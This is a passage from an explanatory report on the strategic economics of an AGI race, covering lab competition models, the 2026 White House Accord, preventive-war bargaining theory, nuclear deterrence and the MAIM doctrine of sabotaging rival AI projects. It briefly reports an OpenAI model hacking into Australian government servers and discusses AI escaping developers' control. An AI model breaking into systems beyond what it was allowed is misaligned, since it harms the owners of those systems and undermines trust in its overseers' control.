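This result is partly circular. Gan assumed that labs put half of their compute into research and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards a head start. The losses from waiting and the neglect of danger to others explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5 percentage points. The calculation shows that labs that believed in a 75 percent chance of catastrophe would need a very strong incentive to go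 this fast, though labs that thought the danger was small would need a much weaker one.

In Gan's lower case, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap, so the neglect of danger to others explains more than the prize does. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 11.8 percent, labs would put more than half of their compute into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier than the average future, but they make it plausible that some labs hurry because they are not very afraid.

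The results also depend on the length of the takeoff period. If it is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share the best choice for every lab. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs facing a 9- or 12-month period put 95 percent of their compute into research, the model's maximum. With a 36-month period, a common rule stretches takeoff to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4 percent. So the common rule is slower and safer over a wide range of assumptions, but the figures 18, 69, 75 and 6 are not forecasts.

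### More labs, or one shared frontier

More competitors make the race much faster. In Gan's model, two labs put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five labs go to the 95 percent limit and face an 81 percent chance. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and causes a smaller share of the danger, so it has more reason to race.

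Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing a fixed stock of resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives every new lab its own compute. As the number of firms grows, they spend more of that stock on speed and less on safety. This is a reason to prefer a few developers, although a government that reduced their number would also concentrate power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that limits on compute can backfire, because firms with few competitors may use extra resources partly to improve safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

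Gan also finds that full publication would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would work from the same frontier. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival at AGI and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to go faster would therefore face the same trade-off between earlier arrival and greater danger as the industry as a whole.

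This requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Gan's calculation leaves out foreign competitors, who would also get the published findings. It also leaves out people who might misuse published methods, because the danger in the model is that AI escapes its developers' control. A government worried about terrorists or a hostile state could accept Gan's reasoning and still oppose publication.

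### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been arguing for a slower pace, called it only "a start".

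Each company promises four layers of controls: internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the checks work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, though it leaves open the possibility of later "laws or regulations".

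Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It changes neither the size of the prize nor how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and each lab can still choose its research share. The accord could still make the race safer by increasing safety work. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would not fall further because the labs would raise their research share to 75 percent in response. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety requirement would lower the chance to 4.1 percent.

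That response is too extreme to take literally. A lab that spent 75 percent of its compute on research and 25 percent on safety would have none left for customers. The model allows this because Gan gives service revenue no weight in the labs' decisions, but a real company would need that revenue to pay for its data centres. Gan also leaves out the possibility of an auditor's objection delaying a release. An accord that let auditors delay releases would affect speed, even if its terms never mentioned speed.

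A voluntary promise to slow down would have a different weakness, because each lab would gain by speeding up again from the pace set by the common rule. If one lab kept the promise and cut its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That drop would be 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

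Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. According to the University of Chicago's account of their work, competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more safety, and all the firms can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab cuts its research drastically, but they hardly respond to a small cut. They would speed up if the prize were a smaller part of the industry's value. A company can therefore do some good by holding back alone, though probably far less than by helping to get a rule that binds everyone.

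This may explain why some companies ask for regulation while they race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that such requests need not be altruistic, since a rule for the whole industry relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. The companies could face legal trouble if they arranged the rule themselves, because competition authorities may object when rivals agree to limit their activities.

### Does great danger stop a race?

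One might expect a contest to end once the participants see that it could kill them all. The economists who have studied this disagree.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that enough danger does stop the race. In their model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

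If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g* and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it in either case. When the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm in the lead does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never will, so pacing is still an equilibrium but racing by both firms is not.

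If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the firms race when the risk is below 0.5, and racing for ever stops being an equilibrium when the risk is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1 they are in a stag hunt, where racing and restraint are both equilibria. Faster progress in safety lowers both thresholds and so favours restraint.

The firms in this model care only about their profits and do not count the loss of other people's lives. A risk too small to make them slow down could therefore still be far too large for everyone else.

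Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger does not deter anyone once a race is under way. In a simplified example, a company expects its rival to deploy AGI very soon, and whoever deploys it has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of them loses 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The company's expected payoff is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, if it deploys first, and −200 if it waits. Deploying is better by 80, and this difference would be the same if the catastrophe's toll were 10,000, because the company expects to bear that risk in either case.

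Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational competitors deploy despite a negative expected value. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more prizes become too small to justify the risk but are still worth taking from a rival. Tan infers that a smaller disaster would not stop the race, since the winner would still take everything. The proposed remedies are heavy liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize, which a later section discusses.

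Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

The disagreement arises from different assumptions about how much one careful company can change. The company Tan describes changes nothing by waiting, because its rival will deploy immediately, with the same risk. In Gan's model, each lab causes a third of the danger, so restraint by one lab removes some of it. A greater danger would also slow the labs if competition stayed equally strong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends entirely on the leader's capability, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until the other firm catches up. That firm may then slow down too.

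Tan's argument is convincing for the last days of a race between equally reckless rivals, but weaker earlier on, when a company can still affect whether its rival deploys. Tan accepts that mutual restraint can be stable if competitors choose it before the race starts, as in the RAND model of the last section. A clear leader, unlike the company in Tan's argument, can also wait without expecting to lose the next day.

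Much then depends on whether rivals can see each other slow down. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, which hides part of their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, firms will keep to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before the others react. When the risk is high enough, firms can keep to a safe pace however long the delay is.

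*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the same difficulty when a decision to stop is final. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point where the danger of continuing outweighs what a firm could gain by continuing alone. If firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. In one of the paper's examples, this can happen only when firms take more than 15 years on average to find out, if time is measured in years. That example has a disaster rate of 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year, and very few firms would find such a race tempting.

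Distrust makes the problem much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational and a 92 percent chance that it will never stop. With the same disaster rate, the two can still agree to stop at once if the news takes somewhat more than 2.3 years on average, because waiting that long for proof would be too dangerous. If the news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first, in the hope that a rational rival will soon follow, is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about seven months.

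## When would a state attack to stop a rival?

A company that distrusts its rivals can keep racing or stop, but a government can also attack, by bombing or sabotaging the leader's data centres or by going to war. War is expensive, so it is not obvious why a rational government would ever prefer it to a deal. The political scientist James Fearon examined this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and much of the later work on preventive attack builds on his answer.

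### Why states fight when a deal would be better

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as the income from a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A *a* and B *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A peaceful division that gives A the share *x* is better for both if

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

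The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the damage war would do to the two sides combined, so as long as war does some damage, some deal is better for both. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning, and war would do each of them damage worth 10% of what is at stake. Both then prefer any division that gives A between 40% and 60%. Fearon gave three reasons why states might fight anyway: private information, commitment problems and stakes that they cannot divide.

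Governments know things about their own forces that their rivals do not. Suppose A must make B a final offer. B would get 0.5 from a war if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, but A does not know which it is. If A offers 0.5, B accepts either way, so there is peace and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.8, but a strong B fights, and that war is worth only 0.3 to A. The low offer is better for A as long as it thinks the probability that B is strong is below 60 percent. If A thinks the probability is 40 percent, it makes the low offer and accepts a 40 percent chance of war.

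A strong B can't prove its strength by boasting, because a weak B would make the same boasts. Some kinds of proof also destroy the advantage they reveal. For example, if a state showed its rival a secret way into the rival's military networks, the rival would close it.

Commitment problems can arise from the advantage of striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if B does, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A will not accept a share below 0.6, and B will not leave it more than 0.4, so no division satisfies both. In general, a stable deal exists only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the advantage is 0.4 and the combined losses are 0.2. Both states would be better off if neither could attack by surprise, but neither can trust the other to wait.

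Fearon thought that indivisible stakes were rare, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. A decisive strategic advantage might be an exception, since two rivals cannot both have supreme power. They could still toss a coin for it and avoid the damage of a war. Robert Powell, another political scientist, pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the loser of the toss might then fight anyway, so the obstacle is again that nobody can enforce the promise.

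### When a state expects to grow weaker

Powell's paper also shows how a commitment problem leads to preventive war. In a simple version of the model, two states divide a new pie worth 1 in every period. One state is in decline, and its probability of winning a war falls from *p*₁ now to *p*₂ from the next period on. War costs the declining state *c*, and the winner takes every pie from then on. The declining state values a pie in the next period at *d* times a pie today, so all the pies are worth 1/(1 − *d*) to it, and fighting now is worth *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

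To keep the peace, the rising state can give up the whole of the present pie, which is worth 1. It would like to promise generous shares of later pies too. But once it is stronger, it has no reason to give more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*, or nothing if that number is negative. Call this amount *S*. The declining state attacks if

*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *dS*.

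With *d* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and *p*₁ = 0.5, war now is worth 5 − 1, or 4.

| Chance of winning later (*p*₂) | What it can secure later (*S*) | Value of peace | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5 | 4.15 | 4 | Peace |
| 40% | 3 | 3.7 | 4 | War |
| 20% | 1 | 1.9 | 4 | War |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 4 | War |

The turning point is a *p*₂ of about 43 percent, so a drop of only seven points in one period is enough to cause war. The speed of the decline matters more than its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 5 percent over nine periods, by five points each time, the rising state could offer enough to keep the peace in every period. If it fell that far in a single period, even an offer of the whole pie would be too small. The dispute about how fast a lead in AI could grow therefore bears on whether a state would attack to stop a rival.

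The war in the last row is a waste for both sides. If the rising state could bind itself to hand over all of the present pie and slightly more than a third of every later one, the declining state would prefer peace. The rising state would keep later pies worth almost 6 in present terms, whereas war would leave it with 4 if it lost 1 in the fighting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that American promises not to abuse a decisive advantage could lower the risk of preventive war in this way. A later section covers whether anyone would believe those promises.

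In Powell's model, power shifts without anyone choosing it, but a state has to decide to build AGI. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined such decisions in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If a rival can see the state arming and would attack to stop it, the state does better not to arm, and there is no war. War becomes a danger when rivals cannot see a programme clearly, because a government may then attack on suspicion. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

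### What would make an attack on an AI project worthwhile?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AGI, using four variables: the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what the attacker would lose by using it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the list in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, from the later RAND edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

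The expected shift is most dangerous if leaders think that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will last for whoever gets it first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, gives a reason to expect some delay. A state would gain wealth or power from AGI only after applying it to particular tasks at a lower cost than other methods.

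The value of an attack also depends on its chance of success and how long its effects last. In Powell's model a war settles the matter permanently, whereas a raid on data centres may not. Suppose that a raid lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, that success would keep the two sides equal for ever, and that failure would leave the attacker with nothing. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the raid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. If success preserved equality for only three years before the rival pulled ahead, even a raid that was certain to succeed would be worth about 0.4, less than the 1 available without fighting.

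Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But a developer can copy a trained model to other sites, and its engineers would still know how to build another after an attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make attacks less effective and more expensive. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes a strategy centred on resilience for avoiding disaster whether AI progress is fast or slow. Such measures would weaken the doctrine of deterrence by sabotage, which depends on AI projects being vulnerable.

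The cost of an attack, *c*, includes retaliation and the risk that a limited strike grows into a larger war. In the same example, attacking stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 4, or 40 percent of the value of all the pies. Suppose a limited war costs 1 and nuclear escalation would add 30, three times the value of all the pies. A government would then attack only if it put the chance of escalation below 10 percent. The 30 is arbitrary, and many people would say it is far too low for a nuclear war. If it were 300, the chance of escalation would have to be below 1 percent.

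The last variable is whether leaders expect an eventual war with the rival, or extreme demands from it once it is stronger. Powell assumes that the rising state takes everything it can. Leaders who expect better treatment have less to fear from decline, and a declining state that confidently expected a third of the benefits in every later period would have no reason to attack. American nuclear weapons could destroy France or Britain, but neither country treats them as a threat. Chinese and American leaders trust each other much less.

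Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Powell's formula suggests why. If a state with a monopoly would win a war with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 after its rival catches up, it does better by attacking at any cost below 8. In the earlier example, where a state was trying to stop a rival's monopoly, the threshold was 4. A monopolist might also have better weapons and defences, which would lower its cost of attacking.

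History supports the first of these judgements more than the second. After the Osirak raid on Iraq, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Soviet officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not. Some American officials argued for preventive war to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s, but the United States never attacked the Soviet Union. These cases are few, though, and none of the governments involved expected its rival to gain the lasting supremacy that some people expect from superintelligence.

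American analysts are already discussing attacks on AI projects. In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that officials rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He asks the government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China gets close to AGI first. He also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com.

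Some summaries left out those warnings. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the report as suggesting strikes and says critics widely consider the idea reckless. A think tank's recommendation is weak evidence about what the American government would do, but it gives Chinese planners who read about it another reason to expect a conflict, and that expectation is one of the conditions that make an attack more likely.

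### Would nuclear deterrence survive AGI?

China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the harm either would suffer by attacking the other depends largely on whether the other could still retaliate. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*. If AGI could find and destroy all of a rival's missiles at once, or shoot them all down after launch, attacking that rival would become much less dangerous. The rival would also have little left to bargain with.

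Fearon argues that this is unlikely in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The chapter looks for countermeasures to several ways AGI might be used against nuclear weapons. If AGI could break into the computers that control the missiles, a government could disconnect them from outside networks. If AGI made missile defence perfect, a government could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI could detect all the smuggling. He offers no countermeasure to AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most pressing problems.

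Some of the limits Fearon describes would apply to any intelligence, however great. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, nobody can predict the choice until the order goes out. A surprise attack on a whole nuclear arsenal happens once, under conditions nobody can rehearse. Simulations of one would rest on many guesses, and it would be hard to tell whether an AGI's were any better than older ones.

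An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them, if the results are independent. To reach 90 percent overall, the attacker needs about 99.9 percent for each launcher. But the results may not be independent. For example, a single flaw in the launchers' communications could reveal every position. A state can reduce this danger by keeping several kinds of weapons, and Fearon's argument relies on the defender having many such options.

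Fearon concludes that invading a nuclear-armed state would remain very dangerous even for an attacker with AGI, and that fear of a rival's AGI does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. In Powell's terms, nuclear weapons keep the cost of war, *c*, high. They also protect part of what a declining state can secure later, so it has less reason to attack now. If nuclear weapons guaranteed the declining state a little over a third of every later pie, it would stay at peace even if *c* were only 1.

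Nuclear weapons might not protect that much. Fearon says that a nuclear-armed state could resist coercion over "truly vital interests", which include its independence but probably not its export markets or influence abroad. A state could keep its nuclear deterrent and still become poor and unimportant compared with a rival that had superintelligence. Whether its leaders would risk nuclear war to avoid that depends on their ambitions.

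A more basic objection is that humans may be bad at guessing what a superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare such guesses to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also criticise Fearon for doubting that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. They reply that a threat need not be improbable just because it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete, but it does not show that a disarming strike is likely. A government planning one would have to risk its own cities on a method it had never tried.

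### War by miscalculation

A state might attack out of fear even if Fearon is right. The probabilities in the bargaining models are governments' own estimates, so a government that wrongly believes that striking first would give it a large advantage has the same reason to attack as one that is correct. According to the editors of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller's chapter argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

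They also give reasons to expect bad estimates. Satellites can count missiles and bombers, but they cannot measure how good an AI system is, and researchers' tests are imprecise. Each side may therefore judge the balance of power in its own favour. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its computer systems. In a crisis, officials would have to decide quickly using huge amounts of AI-generated data, and a third country or group could add convincing fakes.

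A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may let machines decide when to launch them. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but these may not bind every government with nuclear weapons. Automation reduces the incentive for a surprise attack, but it also gives people less time to notice a false alarm.

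Taiwan is a likely place for such a crisis, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government could then attack without deciding to fight a preventive war over AI. It might take more risks over Taiwan because it thought its position was about to get worse.

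In two other chapters of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because companies and governments cut corners on safety and security to keep up.

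Kreps's argument is about private information. If states knew more about each other's AI, they would be less likely to start a war that both expected to win. But openness does not solve a commitment problem. In Powell's model, both sides know everything and still fight if power shifts too quickly. A fast, open race might therefore lead to preventive wars instead of wars caused by miscalculation, while a slow, open race would reduce the risk of both.

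### Is it dangerous to convince leaders that AI is powerful?

Clark concludes from the RAND paper that future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will change the world. On this view, people who brief governments about AI face a dilemma, because an accurate account of its power could encourage an attack.

We can test this claim with Powell's model. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its chance of winning a war will fall from 50 to 5 percent, and that otherwise it will stay at 50 percent. With *d* = 0.9, war now is worth 5 − *c* and peace is worth 1 + 0.9(1 − *q*)(5 − *c*). The government attacks if *q* is high enough to make war now worth more than peace.

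| Cost of war (*c*) | Belief in a collapse (*q*) needed for an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 or more | No belief is strong enough |

A briefing that raised *q* from 10 to 20 percent would be enough to cause an attack if the attacker expected to lose little in a war, but even certainty would not be enough if the expected losses were large enough. Clark's conclusion is therefore correct only if leaders also think that an attack would work and that their own losses would be fairly small. Leaders of two countries with secure nuclear arsenals may never think this about attacking each other.

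Rendall and colleagues agree that disbelief in superintelligence can keep the peace. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. They also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

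If AI does become decisive, leaders will find out eventually, and those who find out late may face a sudden collapse in their position with no time to negotiate. This is a good argument against keeping them uninformed. Leaders who are convinced several years earlier can use that time to set up inspections, protect their nuclear forces and demand a share of the gains. Early knowledge also gives a frightened government longer to plan an attack, but in Powell's model peace fails because the shift is sudden.

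The effect also depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they expect the winner to dominate everyone else, they have a reason to race and to attack. If they learn that superintelligence might escape its owner's control, they have a reason to slow their own programme, but a rival's reckless project also looks more threatening. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. With his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", President Trump tells Chinese leaders that AI will be decisive and that the United States intends to use it to win. The second message may do more harm than the first, because a powerful rival is much more frightening when its leaders sound hostile.

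## Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it without going to war, for example by corrupting its software or wrecking its chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that this threat could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

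### How the threat would work

MAIM is partly a prediction about what rivals would do if one state came close to superintelligence. The rivals would soon face either a dominant state or, if that state lost control, an escaped AI, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer that they would sabotage the project first. The three expect this to become the normal state of affairs, as they write in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article. They recommend making it orderly, so that each side knows what would provoke sabotage and how far it might go.

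The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing all the research. AI that only helps human researchers would not count.

The response would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then attack its computers openly. If that failed, it could bomb the data centres and, as a last step, attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. The early steps let the state show resolve and give the other side a chance to back down.

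The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Main purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To make the project fail |
| Condition for stability | Each side's retaliatory weapons can survive an attack | Each side's AI projects stay open to attack |

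Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, but it is prevention as this report uses the term. MAIM would give a declining state in Powell's model a less destructive way than war to stop a sudden fall in its power. It would also give the state's rival a reason not to start the AI project in the first place.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the idea against deterrence theory. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its checklist requires a red line that everyone understands, that rivals can monitor, and that a state must cross to build superintelligence. The rivals must also be able and willing to act, the harm they threaten must outweigh what the state would gain by crossing the line, and the government they threaten must respond to incentives.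 MIRI concludes that MAIM, as first proposed, fails several of these tests.

### Can rivals see the line being crossed?

AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a recursion may have no clear start date. A state can also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a model trained to program well will probably also be good at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside.

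It might also have very little time. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that if the critics are right, states could agree on an earlier red line.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two ways to fail: a state may miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly. False alarms are a serious problem because the event is rare. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a rival starts a recursion. Its opponent's spies would notice 90 percent of the time, but in a year without a recursion they would wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. The chance that a report is true is then

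(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27 percent.

If two states watched each other this way for ten years and neither started a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be 64 percent. Inspections that cut the yearly rate of false alarms to 0.5 percent would lower that chance to about 10 percent, and 79 percent of reports would then be true.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand such inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a threat tied to a red line is weak until someone can see whether a rival has crossed it. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail.

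Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a government loses nothing by leaving a foreign power grid alone, and it knows when it is attacking one. AI research is an ordinary business that earns money every day, so a vague line would either forbid too much or deter too little. Their escalation ladder is a better reply, because if the first response to an alarm is to spoil a training run, the victim of a false alarm loses some weeks of work and the mistake need not start a war.

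### Would sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to attack. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

AI is making it easier to break into networks. In September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers, as The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) noted. Intelligence services that use such models should be able to get into many companies' systems too. But MAIM depends on the state that is behind in AI being able to sabotage the leader, which can use its better models to find and repair its own weaknesses.

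Getting into an AI project is also easier than doing it lasting damage. MIRI points out that developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something spoils one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, who could turn off the power once they noticed an attack. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but didn't stop either. MIRI admits that the sample of games is small.

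Sabotage would probably delay a project rather than stop it, as a rough calculation shows. If sabotage destroys three months of work twice a year, the project still advances by six months every year. To stop it, each attack would have to undo all the progress made since the last one. If two rivals each set the other back by six months a year, both would move at half speed. That could give safety researchers more time, but engineers busy repairing damage might also take less care.

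Bombing could do more harm. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, are thinking mainly of the few giant sites where companies develop the most advanced models. Destroying those sites would delay the next model, but existing models could continue research in smaller data centres.

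Would the prospect of delay deter anyone? Suppose that superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, the project costs *K*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. If the project is stopped, the state also suffers further damage *h*, such as the loss of data centres that served ordinary customers. The state gives up the project if

*s* > (*V* − *K*) / (*V* + *h*).

With *V* = 100 and *K* = 1, the result depends heavily on the further damage.

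| Further damage if stopped (*h*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |

Rehman and colleagues raise an objection close to the first row, arguing that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. MIRI reaches the related conclusion that the threat would need to include punishment well beyond the AI project, and punishment is more likely to lead to war.

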